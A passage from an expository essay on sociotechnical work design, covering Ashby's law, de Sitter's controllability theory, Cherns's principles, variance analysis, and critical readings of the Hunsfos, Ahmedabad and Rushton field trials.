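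*R* counts only the responses that the clerk has both the discretion to choose and the authority to carry out. So a reform will accomplish nothing if it only increases whichever of authority, information or discretion she already has in plenty. The result is only a lower limit, though, because a clerk with all the responses and records she needs can still choose badly or not care. Ashby's law therefore supports the weak reading of sociotechnical theory's central claim, that design limits what people can do, but does not support the strong one.

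A designer can respond to the limit by giving people more responses and better information, or by reducing the number of disturbances that reach them. Emery's redundancy of functions is an example of the first approach. Dutch researchers developed a theory that combines the two.

### Why divided work is harder to control

De Sitter, den Hertog and Dankbaar (1997) take *controllability* as the aim of design. Citing Ashby, they define it as a function of the ratio of a system's opportunities for varying its processes to the variation that circumstances require. An organisation with high controllability can achieve a range of objectives. They prefer this aim to a particular target, such as quick delivery, because nobody knows which problems the organisation will face later.

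They also reject joint optimisation, at least in its traditional form. In their view, no subsystem is purely social or purely technical, because every function in a workplace involves both people and equipment. They object that designers who draw up separate social and technical options, and then count the pluses and minuses of each, never consider how the two fit together. They think designers should work on the structure of the whole, which consists of the *production structure* (how the organisation groups and connects the work) and the *control structure* (how it allocates decisions about that work).

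De Sitter and colleagues describe structure with seven parameters. The first three concern production, and the other four concern control. The examples from the returns desk are invented.

| Parameter | What a high value could mean for returned goods |
|---|---|
| Functional concentration | Every type of return passes through the same departments |
| Performance differentiation | Separate units prepare the work, support it and carry it out |
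| Performance specialisation | One clerk checks receipts, another inspects goods, a third pays |
| Separation of performance and control | Clerks process cases and supervisors decide them |
| Control specialisation | Separate departments control stock, fraud and service quality |
| Control differentiation | Different levels decide individual cases, procedures and policy |
| Division of control functions | One person notices a problem, another judges it, a third chooses the action |

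Conventional bureaucracies tend to have high values on all seven, which makes the organisation complex even though each job is simple. According to de Sitter and colleagues, this complexity makes disturbances more likely, because every division of the work creates another point at which one unit depends on another. It also makes the organisation more sensitive to disturbances, because the people at each point have fewer means of correcting them.

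Suppose a store splits the handling of returns into five steps, and each handover goes wrong 5% of the time. With four handovers, 0.95⁴, or 81%, of returns get through without a handover fault. If one clerk handled the whole return, there would be no handovers. A clerk at the fourth step who receives the wrong item also cannot go back to the first step to see what happened. Pullers on the conventional longwall had the same problem whenever they found the fillers' coal in their way.

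The example is one-sided because it includes the errors that dividing the work creates but not those it prevents. A clerk who inspects only kettles may catch defects that a generalist would miss. Dividing the work reduces errors overall if specialists prevent more errors than the handovers add, which can be determined only by counting both.

The most distinctive part of the Dutch theory is its rule that designers should change the production structure before the control structure. Redesigning production reduces the variation that people have to cope with, while redesigning control only helps them use whatever options the production structure leaves them. If designers reverse the order, managers hand over control of a task in which there is little to control. Even if the Durham managers had given each conventional group complete authority over its own task, the cuttermen would still have had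 no reason to worry about the fillers.

The first step is usually *parallelisation*, splitting the flow of orders into independent streams, each with its own people. The general insurance division of Nationale-Nederlanden, which had 1,200 employees, was organised by product, with fire, motor and travel insurance kept apart. After the redesign, regional teams dealt with all products for a particular group of intermediaries. The next step is *segmentation*, in which designers divide each stream where the fewest connections cross. In the insurer's regional teams, one subgroup accepted risks and another assessed claims.

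St Antonius Vesselheads, a manufacturer of parts for pressure vessels with 140 employees, replaced departments for processes such as welding and machining with three units, each responsible for a family of products. One department still prepared the metal plate and did the finishing and shipping for all three units. Both cases illustrate the method but don't test it, because a change of structure on paper is little evidence of how many disturbances there were before and after.

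Whether parallelisation reduces the complexity of inputs exponentially depends on how complexity is measured, though De Sitter and colleagues claim that it always does. If twelve types of order can each be present or absent, a single workshop faces 2¹², or 4,096, possible combinations. If they are divided into three streams of four, each stream faces 16. But if complexity means the number of pairs of order types that can interfere with each other, the total falls from 66 to 18, a large reduction but not an exponential one.

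Parallel streams also weaken Emery's kind of reserve capacity, because spare people in one team don't make up for a shortage in another. Take two teams of seven all-rounders, each responsible for the same five tasks as in the earlier illustration. Both teams can cover all their work on 95% of days. If the same fourteen people formed one pool, they could cover all ten positions on 99% of days. Separating the teams gives up some mutual cover in return for fewer interfaces. Teams can recover some of that cover by lending each other people, but somebody then has to coordinate the lending.

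For individual jobs, De Sitter and colleagues define the quality of work as a function of the control capacity built into a task divided by the control capacity the task requires. A hard job can therefore be good if it provides ample means of control, and a simple job can be bad if small problems keep arising that the worker cannot fix. This is a sensible way to compare jobs, and designers can use it to decide what to look for and in what order. But the ratio has no natural unit, so measuring it would require a separate counting scheme.

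### When one of the three is missing

De Sitter and colleagues divide control into perceiving, judging and selecting an action. Roughly, perceiving requires information, judging requires discretion, and putting the selected action into effect requires authority. Work designs often give a worker two of these but not the third.

If authority is missing, the worker knows what is wrong and what she would do about it, but has to persuade somebody else. This causes delay, and in a connected process the fault moves on to the next stage while she waits. Decisions also get worse, because the person who decides usually knows less about the case than the worker does. If a supervisor approves nearly every request, the approval step only adds delay. A supervisor who refuses often will sometimes do so because of objections the worker could have answered if she had been present.

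A worker who has authority and discretion but no information can act immediately but has to guess. Mumford's "semi-autonomous" groups can be in this position, unlike her "self-managing" ones. Giving a group more authority can even leave it less well informed. Mumford reports a lesson from Volvo's Kalmar plant, where a single group assembled an entire car, that self-managing groups separated by space or time found it harder to coordinate than bureaucratically organised groups and needed excellent information systems. This is probably because a foreman who goes from one shift to the next passes on news as well as orders. When the company removes the foreman, the planner and the quality controller, the group takes over their decisions but loses the information they used to share with one another, unless somebody creates another way to provide it.

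Data alone may not be enough. Trist describes a new metal mine in Australia, studied by Emery, where everyone needed a mental map of the whole process, and he calls this map the essential control in the system. A clerk with a screen full of sales figures has little information in the relevant sense if she does not know which ones should worry her. (In 1976 Albert Cherns, an associate of the Tavistock, made it a principle of design that information should go first to the people who will act on it.)

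A worker without discretion may have the information to see that the prescribed answer is wrong for a particular case and the authority to carry out that answer, but she cannot choose another. She can apply the rule and produce a bad result in her own name, or break it and keep quiet. If she breaks it, the rule will appear to work in the records, and the people who wrote it will have no reason to change it. An employer may still have good reasons to withhold discretion. A fixed rule lets customers know what to expect and prevents a clerk from favouring her friends. When cases are alike, withholding discretion is consistent with Ashby's law, since a few standard responses are enough for a few kinds of disturbance.

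In all three situations, a manager may see the same slow cases, poor decisions and frequent referrals to superiors at the returns desk. To tell the situations apart, the manager has to find out whether the clerk knew the right answer, whether she was free to choose it, and whether her choice would have taken effect without a second signature. Training would help only if the clerk didn't know the right answer.

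### Boundary management

Trist acknowledges that no group inside an organisation can be completely autonomous. Other people supply its materials, use its output and decide its budget. Sociotechnical theorists therefore keep supervisors but change their role to *boundary management*. The supervisor secures the group's inputs and looks after its relations with the rest of the organisation, and leaves the internal work to the group. The deputies on the composite face in Durham had moved towards this role.

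The American researcher Seymour Melman studied a much larger example, the Standard Motor Company in Coventry, in the early 1950s. Trist reports that it had 12,000 workers and only 70 foremen, about one for every 170 workers. Workers at the car plant formed fifteen "gangs" of 50 to 500 people, which controlled promotion and job allocation and negotiated a large bonus based on output. The foremen, in Trist's words, "controlled the boundaries of productive activities, not the people." Over five years the company gained market share, and its unit costs were lower than its competitors' even though it paid much higher wages. A large factory could evidently run with very few foremen, but nobody can say how much this contributed to the company's success, because the company also had its own union agreement and introduced automated equipment early.

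Supervisors who no longer direct each person's work in detail can look after more people, so the organisation needs fewer levels of management. In the East Midlands coalfield, the area manager W. V. Sheppard was developing a method of continuous mining with autonomous groups of 20 to 25 men. Trist found that it required one fewer level of management underground. He concluded that several levels above the pits were also unnecessary, and noted that the industry eventually abolished them. Their abolition is limited support for his conclusion, because the industry was shrinking and had other reasons to cut its administration.

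Authority inside the boundary can be held at more than one level. At the Arvida works of Alcan, a Canadian aluminium producer, Trist observed task groups of six that decided how to regulate their own activities on a shift. The workforce of the whole division decided how the groups should govern themselves and whether to try autonomous groups at all. Gerald Susman's analysis of group autonomy, which Trist considers the most systematic, likewise distinguishes decisions about a group's independence, its self-government and its day-to-day regulation of work. A group may have plenty of freedom in one of these areas but hardly any in another.

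The boundary also moves as production groups become more capable. Trist says they tend to take over some maintenance, set their own machines, and negotiate directly with the departments that supply them or use their output. De Sitter and colleagues count participation in boundary control as part of a complete group task. The supervisor then manages less alone and negotiates more. Mumford warns that negotiation is very difficult to manage once it replaces orders as the main tool of management.

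A group's discretion depends partly on how much slack its targets and resources leave it. A supervisor who gives no orders inside the group can still control it closely by setting its output target, staffing and delivery times. The members may be free to choose any method, but these limits can ensure that only one method will work. When management in Durham ordered a deeper cut, it did not interfere with how the composite teams organised themselves, but every filler had more coal and stone to shift.

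## How is a work system designed on these principles?

In 1976 Albert Cherns condensed the Tavistock researchers' practice into nine design principles, which he revised in 1987. According to Psych Safety's summary of the first version, *The Principles of Sociotechnical Design*, he argued for them more on grounds of efficiency and reliability than of morality. Most of the principles concern where to put authority, information or discretion, or where to set the boundaries between groups' work. The others cover rewards, job quality and the design process.

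### Cherns's principles

Cherns's rule for authority concerns *variances*, which are departures from the expected state of the work that affect the result unless someone corrects them. Designers should eliminate variances if they can, and otherwise have people control them as close as possible to where they arise. This rules out the usual practice of passing problems up to a supervisor or along to an inspector. Mumford (2006), in *The story of socio-technical design*, puts the rule slightly differently, saying that the group that experiences a problem should solve it. In the Durham mines, the two versions would have given the problem to different groups, because the fillers left coal on the face and the pullers had to deal with it. The versions agree only if fillers and pullers belong to the same group.

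The 1987 revision made authority a separate principle. *ソシオ・テクニカル・デザインの原則の展開と今日的意義* (森田 [Morita], 2007), a Japanese review of how the principles developed, lists it as "power and authority". People who are responsible for a result should have authority over the equipment, materials and other resources needed to achieve it. For example, a store should not hold a returns clerk responsible for the length of the queue if only her supervisor has the code to the till.

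Information should go first to the people who will act on it. Mumford contrasts this with bureaucratic companies, which collect figures on the efficiency of lower levels for management. She would give the figures first to the group whose work they measure. Managers can still see them, but must not keep them to themselves or delay them until the group can no longer use them.

The main principle for discretion is *minimal critical specification*, which Cherns took from P. G. Herbst. Designers should fix only what is essential, and leave the rest to those who do the work. Mumford says people often take this to mean giving a group clear objectives and letting it choose its methods. That is a good rule for many jobs but a poor definition, because the method itself is sometimes essential. A food factory, for example, has to require handwashing, not just give staff the objective of keeping customers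 healthy. Trist thinks the principle also applies to timing, so designers should postpone as many decisions as they can, some of them until the plant is running and its workers can take part.

Cherns also wanted workers to have more skills than their daily tasks require, which Emery called redundancy of functions. Without those skills, a group could not use much of the discretion it received.

Boundaries between groups should fall at natural breaks in the work, such as a change of technology or a gap in time, and should not stop people from sharing knowledge. Designers should not separate two groups just because they belong to different trades if each needs to know what the other is doing.

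Under "support congruence", pay, promotion and management's own conduct must reinforce the behaviour the design depends on. For example, a store that relies on its clerks to help one another should not rank them by individual sales. Under the principle on human values, jobs should be reasonably demanding, let people learn and make some of their own decisions, provide support from others, connect with life outside work and lead to a desirable future.

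These principles rule out many designs without settling on one, and they can conflict. Suppose head office enters the wrong price for a kettle, and customers complain at the returns desk. Under control at the source, head office would correct the price, but the clerk has to answer to the customer. Cherns's list includes no rule for deciding which consideration matters more. Trist similarly concedes that the six requirements for a good job are "too general" to redesign work from until someone links them to objective features of the job, such as the length of the work cycle.

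One response is to work out which requirements depend on which others. *What To Do When You Cant Have It All* proposes a theory of these "sociotechnical dependencies" and reports that it significantly distinguished higher-performing manufacturers from lower-performing ones. This result is encouraging, though successful manufacturers may find the requirements easier to meet. More than 50 industrial sites in the United States have used software based on the theory. The older response is to study the particular work in enough detail to see what each principle would change.

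### Variance analysis

Sociotechnical designers use *variance analysis*, part of a nine-step procedure that Emery and his colleagues developed in Norway and that Trist later condensed. After a general look at the workplace, the designers list its "unit operations", the steps that change the state of the material or product. They then list the variances, mark which ones cause which, and pick out the key variances. For each key variance, they record where it arises, where someone notices it, who corrects it and what that person needs. Later steps cover how workers see their own roles, the departments that supply the workplace or use its output, and management's plans.

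In an invented example, a bakery has four operations: mixing, proving (letting the dough rise), baking and packing. Mixers follow a recipe card. Racks of dough then pass through the proving room on a fixed timer, and a machine loads them into the oven. The designers list six variances in a matrix, where a cross means that the variance in that column directly causes the variance in that row.

| Variance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
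|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Flour warmer or colder than usual (mixing) | | | | | |
| 2. Dough temperature off target (mixing) | × | | | | |
| 3. Dough over- or under-risen (proving) | | × | | | |
| 4. Oven too hot or too cool (baking) | | | | | |
| 5. Loaf too big or too small (baking) | | | × | × | |
| 6. Loaf does not fit its bag (packing) | | | | | × |

The packers complain about loaves that don't fit the bags. Tracing the crosses backwards from row 6 leads to the size of the loaf, then to either the oven or the rising of the dough, and from there to the temperature of the dough and the flour.

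Trist calls a variance "key" if it significantly affects the quantity or quality of production and also its operating or social costs. The matrix cannot identify key variances by itself because it does not show how often a variance occurs or what it costs. Counting how many other variances each one affects can also mislead. Flour temperature affects four others and dough temperature only three, but the bakery cannot control how warm the flour is on delivery. The mixers can offset warm flour by using cooler water, so the designers treat dough temperature as the key variance.

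They then draw up a table of how people control the main variances at present.

| Variance | Where it arises | Where someone notices it | Who corrects it | What correction requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dough temperature | Mixing | Packing, three hours later | Nobody | Mixers need a thermometer and permission to change the water |
| Rising of the dough | Proving | Packing, two hours later | Nobody | Someone has to look at the dough and be able to override the timer |
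| Oven temperature | Baking | Baking | The baker | Nothing more, since he has a gauge and controls the heat |

Control of dough temperature needs redesign, though the oven does not. The mixers set the temperature but never learn how it affected the loaves, while the packers see the effect but can only throw the loaves away.

### An inspector or better-equipped mixers

Suppose the mixers start a batch of 200 loaves every half hour, and a delivery of warm flour spoils every batch from six o'clock onwards. The first bad loaves reach the packers at nine. By then the mixers have made six batches, so the bakery loses 1,200 loaves.

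The manager first thinks of hiring an inspector. If the inspector stands at the packing table, customers will get fewer bad loaves, but the bakery will still lose all six batches. If he checks the dough as it leaves the proving room, an hour after mixing, he can raise the alarm after two batches, and the loss falls to 400 loaves. But somebody must still change the water. If the mixers have to follow the card, the inspector must first find a manager who can authorise a change, and the bakery loses another batch with each half hour of delay.

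The alternative is to equip the mixers to work out the water temperature themselves. Bakers' rule of thumb is to multiply the desired dough temperature by three, then subtract the flour temperature, the room temperature and an allowance for heat from the mixing machine. For dough at 26°C, with flour and room at 22°C and an allowance of 16°C, the water should be at 18°C. If the flour arrives at 31°C, the water should be at 9°C. A card that prescribes water at 18°C would then produce dough at 29°C, however carefully the mixers followed it.

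Mixers who measure the flour's temperature before mixing can avoid the loss, while those who measure only the finished dough lose one batch. To do this, they need information from a thermometer and regular reports from the packers. They need authority to draw chilled water and hold back a bad batch. They also need discretion, which the bakery can provide by rewriting the card to specify the dough temperature and let them choose the water temperature. Minimal critical specification is especially useful here because the old card specified the wrong temperature.

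The second remedy looks better in this example partly because the mixers can measure the fault at the source and correct it easily. If the problem were a quality of the flour that shows only in the finished loaf, they could do little, and inspection after baking might be the best option. An independent check is also worth having if a missed fault could injure someone, as a metal fragment in the bread could. And if the bakery pays its mixers by the batch, a mixer who holds one back loses money, so the mixers may not use the new thermometer. Under the principle of support congruence, the designers would have to change the pay as well.

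### The Hunsfos pulp mill

The method comes from Hunsfos, a pulp and paper mill in southern Norway with 900 to 1,000 employees, where one of the four field experiments in the Norwegian industrial democracy programme took place. Engelstad (1969) describes the work he supervised there from 1964 to 1967 in *Socio-technical approach to problems of process control*. The researchers could see fairly easily which tasks belonged together in a coal mine, but they needed the matrix to work this out in a pulp mill, where each property of the material depends on several others along a continuous process.

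They built it with the company's process technologists and used it first to choose a department. The chemical pulp department boiled wood chips in acid, screened out impurities and bleached the fibres. If its operators failed to deal with variations in the timber, the paper mill downstream could respond only by downgrading the paper. The analysis also showed that some jobs the mill treated as separate were connected. The boilermen and the bleachers both removed lignin, the substance that binds and colours the fibres, so the right amount of boiling depended on what the bleachers would do later. Sixteen hours passed between filling a boiler and emptying it, so the men had to cooperate across shifts.

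One fault resembled the bakery's. About an hour after screening of a new batch began, laboratory workers prepared test sheets showing how clean the pulp was. The screener could have used them to correct the batch he was working on. Instead, the laboratory sent them to the foreman, who was often out of his office, and to supervisors in other departments. Engelstad notes that the workers had no trouble reading the sheets and that nobody would have lost anything if the sheets had gone to them.

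Rerouting a piece of paper would not be enough, though. The researchers found from the records that one of the four boilers was especially good for a certain kind of wood. A boilerman had worked this out long before and kept it to himself. Each man had a single, strictly defined job, and Engelstad thinks the system gave the men no encouragement to share what they knew. The foremen made this worse by doing the unpredictable jobs themselves when operators refused to do them without extra pay. The existing bonus depended on the number of batches, although the paper machines were usually the bottleneck and management was worried about quality.

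Under the new design, operators trained for all the tasks in the department. They got their own repairman for small breakdowns, an information centre, telephones, meetings and an elected representative on each shift. From January 1966, they also received a small group bonus based on four measures of pulp quality.

The average weekly quality bonus was 45% higher in the second half-year of the experiment than in the first, and it then settled at 24% higher. These figures overstate what the redesign achieved, because the first half-year, which was already part of the experiment, had unusually bad timber. Some of the improvement must reflect better wood. Engelstad says quality stayed above its level before the experiment, and that the company agreed. Chemical consumption also fell, but it had already been falling.

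The change in communication is more informative because communication is what the researchers had set out to change. Engelstad reports that contacts between operators rose from 26 to 44 per shift, while their contacts with laboratory technicians did not change. These figures come from interviews, so they may not be exact. The boilermen also began to cook the pulp less and the bleachers to bleach it more, and Engelstad thinks this shows they were considering the department as a whole. The group bonus could also explain this, since it gave each man a reason to care about the final pulp.

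An engineer at a 1969 symposium asked how the researchers had ruled out an improvement due merely to the attention the workers received. Engelstad said they had done nothing to avoid such an effect and that he would rather make it permanent. That is a reasonable aim for a manager, but because the researchers did not control for the effect, nobody can say how much of the gain came from the variance analysis, the training, the bonus or the researchers' presence.

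In the summer of 1966 management became concerned about the cost of materials, but Engelstad found no effect on how the operators ran the process. The bonus had put quality into terms the operators could use, whereas nobody had done the same for the cost of materials. This is one case, but it fits the weak reading of the theory well, because the operators did not pursue an aim that their work gave them no way to pursue.

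### Work that does not run in a line

In a pulp mill, a definite material moves in one direction, so variances do too. Calvin Pava, a student of Trist's, argued in the 1980s that much office work lacks these features. According to Austrom and Ordowich in *North American Design of Nonroutine Work Systems (1980s–1990s)*, he thought the nine-step method assumes definable inputs and outputs, a sequence of steps, and variances that pass only from earlier steps to later ones. In research and development, a late finding may change the team's original question, and a matrix drawn up beforehand cannot capture that change.

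Pava proposed that designers of such work should instead map "deliberations", the exchanges and reflection through which people make sense of a topic. For each deliberation, they would record where it takes place, who takes part and who should. A hospital deciding whether to adopt a new treatment, for example, might find that the nurses who would administer it never joined the discussion. The participants in a deliberation form a temporary coalition and need not share skills or belong to a permanent group. Pava did not reject variance analysis for routine clerical work, and designers had used the older methods successfully on airline-ticket processing. His objection therefore limits where the method applies, but does not rule out its use in the bakery or the pulp mill.

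### Who does the designing

Cherns's first principle, compatibility, is that the design process must match its aims. According to STS Roundtable's *Renewal of the Conceptual Foundation for STS Design (STSD)*, an organisation that wants participation has to let people help design the jobs they will do. Experts therefore may not design a self-managing workplace and then present it to the staff. Cherns also held that design is never complete, and in 1987 he added that the transition needs organising, because people have to keep the old system running while they build the new one.

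Hunsfos only partly met this standard, because the workers could influence the changes but others had largely defined the problem. Trist describes an action group of workers, technicians and supervisors that diagnosed its own department's problems. But in Engelstad's account, the researchers and technologists constructed the matrix, and the research team later handed the initiative to a committee with one representative each for management, the foremen and the operators.

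After Fred Emery returned to Australia in 1969, he and his wife Merrelyn developed a two-stage method called *participative design*. In the first stage, a "search conference", participants consider the organisation's surroundings and where it should be heading. In the design workshop that follows, the people who do the work assess their present jobs against the six requirements, list their skills, and redraw the structure so that groups coordinate their own tasks. Experts explain the concepts but do not produce the design. The method makes good use of what workers know and lets them settle conflicts that the principles leave open. But the Emerys had already decided that self-managing groups were the right structure, so participants who preferred a supervisor could not choose to have one.

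Mumford applied the same idea to computer systems in her method, ETHICS (Effective Technical and Human Implementation of Computer-based Systems). A design group that includes future users examines what is inefficient about the present system and what makes the jobs unsatisfying. The group sets objectives for efficiency and job satisfaction, draws up technical and social options, and looks for the combination that best meets both sets of objectives. De Sitter and colleagues object to separate technical and social lists of this kind, although the last step is meant to combine them.

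In the 1970s most of Mumford's projects involved lower-level clerical staff whose employers were introducing computer systems for sales accounts, stock control and invoicing. According to Mumford, the companies wanted staff to welcome the systems, and hoped to avoid technical failures and trouble with the unions. A company with these motives could allow real participation, but it could also keep the decision to buy a computer for itself and consult its clerks only on the rest.

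Participation also does not settle who represents whom. Mumford reports that Danish employees differed in their interests and in the solutions they wanted. Sociotechnical consultants criticised the German programme of the 1970s for leaving everything to the unions and excluding shop-floor workers from the discussions. In the bakery, the packers might want the mixers to test every batch, and the mixers might see this as more work for the same pay. A design group can negotiate a compromise, but it cannot use the matrix to decide how to weigh one group's convenience against another's.

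Chris Clegg, a British psychologist, published a revised set of principles in 2000 with computer-based systems in mind. He kept the rule that people should control problems at their source, and added that a system should make its problems visible. He also made the division of tasks between people and machines an explicit design decision. *Advancing socio-technical systems thinking* (Davis, Challenger and colleagues, 2014), which Clegg co-wrote, treats his statement that "design is systemic" as the core of the approach. A company that changes one part of its organisation without considering the others will get less from the change.

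The same paper repeats the criticism that sociotechnical specialists have mostly redesigned jobs around information technology, or tried to win users' support for it, and have had much less influence on the technology itself. If the bakery has already bought mixing machines that fix the water temperature at 18°C, the dough will be too warm whatever a design group writes on the recipe card. As a remedy, the American engineer Louis Davis had proposed requiring technology designers to offer at least two ways of doing the job.

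## Did later field trials confirm the coal-mine results, and under what conditions?

In Durham the Tavistock researchers compared two existing ways of working, whereas most later trials introduced group working deliberately. That ought to give better evidence, because the same workplace can be compared before and after the change. Trist counts the best known of these trials as successes, but the gains in output are less certain than he suggests. The trials also usually changed pay or job security along with the organisation of the work, as had happened in Durham.

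### The loom sheds at Ahmedabad

The first trial outside mining began in March 1953 at the Calico Mills in Ahmedabad, western India, where the Tavistock consultant A. K. Rice reorganised part of the weaving. *Productivity and Social Organization* (Rice, 2013; first published 1958) calls the work "operational" or "action" research, meaning that Rice was trying to improve the mill while he studied it. Trist says the results surpassed expectations. *No Labour, No Meal* (Hänsel, 2025), a history of wages in the city's mills, gives a much less favourable account based partly on Rice's unpublished field notes.

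A loom makes cloth by passing a weft thread back and forth across a sheet of warp threads. On the mill's older looms, a person had to replace the bobbin of weft whenever it ran out. The new automatic looms replaced the bobbins themselves and stopped when a warp thread broke, which left the weaver with fewer skilled tasks. "The automatic loom itself had become the weaver," Rice wrote. The shed still had twelve occupations, including people who only filled magazines with bobbins, oiled machines or carried cloth. Weavers and the "jobbers" who oversaw and maintained the looms earned piece rates, while everyone else received a monthly wage.

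On 48 automatic looms, Rice combined these jobs into three activities: weaving, maintenance, and services such as sweeping and carrying. He formed small groups whose members could each do several of the old jobs, with five grades from group leader down to a newcomer whom the group had not yet accepted. This trial ran until November 1953. From January to November 1954, he tried a similar scheme on 127 of the mill's 2,400 non-automatic looms. The mill fitted these looms with a device that stops the loom when a warp thread breaks.

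According to Trist, Rice only mentioned through an interpreter that a group of workers might take responsibility for a group of looms, and the workers came back the next day with their own scheme. Hänsel describes Rice as the designer. They could both be right, because the workers may well have taken up the idea of groups eagerly while Rice and the managers settled the grades, bonuses and hours. Most of the later complaints were about pay and grades.

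### How well did the looms run?

Rice measured efficiency by counting the weft threads a loom inserted in a shift, as a percentage of the number it would have inserted if it had never stopped. He aimed for 80%. In the first eleven days, Hänsel reports, efficiency rose to almost 100%, partly because workers from other sheds had joined in. The company had to post guards at lunchtime to stop people from working. But by the end of the trial, the average had fallen well below 80%. Damage rose from about 31% before March 1953 to 40% in June, although Rice warned that the inspectors' prejudices made such comparisons unreliable.

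Hänsel interprets the fall in efficiency as resistance to more intensive work, but it could also be a return to normal after an exceptional start. Rice was at the mill when the trial began and went back to London for the summer, so some of the early enthusiasm may have been a response to his attention. Either way, eleven days near 100% are weak evidence of what the groups could keep up. Her figures cover only the first months, though. Trist reports that the automatic sheds still performed well many years later, so the groups may have improved after the period she describes.

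The measure can also be misleading, because efficiency could rise while each shift made slightly less cloth. Rice shortened the shift from eight hours to seven, with a break after every hour and three-quarters. A loom running at 80% efficiency for eight hours produces 6.4 hours' worth of cloth, while one running at 90% for seven hours produces 6.3.

The change helped the company introduce the night shift it had long wanted. If the night shift was as long as the others, three shifts at 80% would give 16.8 hours of weaving a day, compared with 12.8 from two of the old shifts. The second trial also required the mill to remove 33 workers who had no place in the new groups. The company could therefore produce more cloth per loom each day, and more per worker, without any loom running more efficiently. With a single efficiency figure, one cannot distinguish these gains from an improvement in how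 the group worked.

### Pay and job security

The reorganisation also changed earnings. Hänsel gives these monthly figures, in rupees, for the non-automatic shed. The last column adds the average bonus to the new basic wage.

| Job before | Earnings before | New grade | Basic wage plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line jobber | 139 | A (group leader) | 186 |
| Weaver | 66 | B+ | 160 |
| Weaver | 66 | B | 147 |
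| Weaver | 66 | C | 115 |
| Oiler | 28 | D | 70 |

A weaver who entered grade B more than doubled these earnings. If he also drew the flat cost-of-living allowance of 62 rupees before and after the change, his total pay rose by about 63%. A rise of that size might make people work harder almost however their work was organised.

Yet the 1954 trial on non-automatic looms, which brought the larger pay rise, seems to have gone worse than the first trial, on automatic looms. By Hänsel's figures, a weaver in the automatic shed earned 128 rupees before the change, and a fully skilled group member earned 132 after it. Workers supported the 1954 trial much less than the first, and the non-automatic sheds eventually returned to conventional working, while the automatic sheds kept their groups. Pay alone therefore doesn't explain how the groups fared, although the sheds differed in too many ways for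 this to be a fair test of its effect.

In the first weeks, some workers asked for compensation because the higher machine speed had cut their earnings, and others said the standards for the quality bonus were too strict. One man told Rice that he was "all for brotherhood", but not if another group would pay him two more pies (very small coins).

Some workers also gained job security. The mill kept a pool of *badlis*, substitutes who applied each day for the places of absent workers. In Emery's terms, they were a redundancy of parts. Rice's groups needed the same members every day, so the mill issued permanent passes for the experimental shed. The passes were valid only there and only during the study, and a worker who returned to his old position lost his permanent status. A former badli who disliked his group therefore had a strong reason to stay and keep quiet.

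The Textile Labour Association, the city's established union, tried to have the Industrial Court stop the trial, but none of the workers would testify against it. Trist reports that they also stood by the scheme when Communist Party members came to the city to agitate against it. Their refusal to testify is evidence that they did not want to go back. But it doesn't settle how freely they supported the change, because they might have been defending the passes and the pay, and according to Hänsel, the weavers involved did not belong to the union.

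### The discretion the weavers already had

Trist presents the change as a move from conventional to autonomous working, but Rice's notes suggest that the weavers already had a good deal of autonomy, though of another kind. Each weaver formally worked alone, but in practice neighbours minded one another's looms, and anyone could leave to eat when he liked. Hänsel says senior managers did not know who was in the shed at any given hour. Rice wrote that people were working for as little as 30% of the shift, an estimate he admitted came from inadequate studies.

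The new groups could divide several tasks among themselves, but their members could no longer come and go so freely, because one person's absence now disrupted everyone else's work. Rice wanted to "organise" the time the weavers spent away from their looms, and replaced their informal arrangements with fixed breaks. Any rise in output might have come from the weavers' reduced control over their time as much as from their new freedom to share out tasks. Nobody measured how much autonomy they had before, so the trial cannot show whether autonomy raised output.

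The women in the winding department, who prepared yarn for the looms, expected a similar exchange. Rice wanted to replace their piece rates with a flat wage, and some told him they were afraid of losing control over how fast they worked and of supervisors pressing them harder. They also fetched their own yarn and delivered what they had wound, so each completed a whole task. Rice thought this kept them away from their machines for too long and suggested that a labourer could do the carrying. That change would have broken up the kind of whole task that sociotechnical theorists usually try to create.

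Some of the best support for the coal-mine findings comes from the warping department next door. Warpers earned a bonus for the length of yarn they produced, but nothing for loading the frame with bobbins first. Whichever shift loaded the frame lost money and the next shift collected the bonus, which led to rivalry between the shifts. As on the conventional longwall, management had paid each shift separately for work that depended on what the previous shift had done. Rice never managed to bring this department into his scheme, so the case shows that the same problem arises in a very different industry, but not that group working cures it.

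Sharing a bonus did not automatically create cooperation either. Some weavers had looms that stood idle for longer at each stop. Weavers with faster looms asked why they should share their bonus with them, and weavers with slower looms also thought the sharing unfair. The Durham composite men had shared their pay equally, but the Ahmedabad groups had several grades, and their members worked on unequal machines. Rice thought each non-automatic group needed a helper, but the helper was outside the grading scheme and got no bonus.

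Eric Miller, another Tavistock researcher, returned to the mill in 1970. Trist cites his finding that the automatic sheds had kept their groups and that performance and satisfaction remained high. Hänsel cites another finding from Miller's follow-up, that some grade C workers did the same work as those in grade B for less money and hardly ever moved up. These findings are compatible, since a group can last for seventeen years if most members prefer it to the alternative, even when those on its lowest grades have good reason to complain.

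Historians also disagree about how far Rice's results apply outside Ahmedabad. Banerjee and Bloomfield (2019), in *Disorganizing through texts*, argue from archival research that he made the mill seem more orderly than it was by leaving out its context, and so they question whether the theory applies generally. Hänsel thinks they overstate how far a Western expert imposed the project, because the Sarabhai family, who owned the mill, took an active part in it. Her correction to the history does not resolve the problem with the theory, because local owners, pass systems and caste divisions between departments may all have affected the result, and a manager elsewhere would not have these same conditions.

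### A coal mine in Pennsylvania

In the 1970s Trist and his colleagues Gerald Susman and Grant Brown introduced autonomous groups at the Rushton coal mine in Pennsylvania. The miners cut the coal with machines called continuous miners, carried it away in shuttle cars, and left pillars of coal standing to support the roof. Management and the union supervised the project through a joint committee. The union joined because it hoped the project would improve safety.

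Trist says that the experimental section did about as well as the British composite groups on both productivity and safety, but he gives no figures. He mentions Paul Goodman's independent 1979 evaluation of the project without saying whether Goodman agreed with him. This omission is unfortunate because Trist had helped to run the project.

The experimental section also fit poorly with the rest of the mine. Its members received the top rate of pay, and other miners resented their privileges. The resentment sharpened when some inexperienced recruits won top-rate places on a second autonomous section after more experienced men had withdrawn their applications. No one had broken the seniority rules, but the issue split the union.

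Resentment can distort a comparison between the sections. Suppose both start with an output of 100, the autonomous section stays at 100, and the other miners become so annoyed that their output falls to 95. The autonomous section looks about 5% better without having improved. It could also look worse without having declined, if the other section worked harder to prove that it deserved the same pay. To detect either effect, a researcher would need to compare each section with its own earlier record as well as with the other section.

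Trist concludes that applying classical experimental design to a real workplace is dangerous because conditions keep changing. He is right that a mine can't be controlled like a laboratory, but changing conditions make a comparison more necessary, since the experimental section's output might have changed anyway. The Rushton project needed several sections that started at different times, each with a record from before the change, and the same pay offered to everyone.

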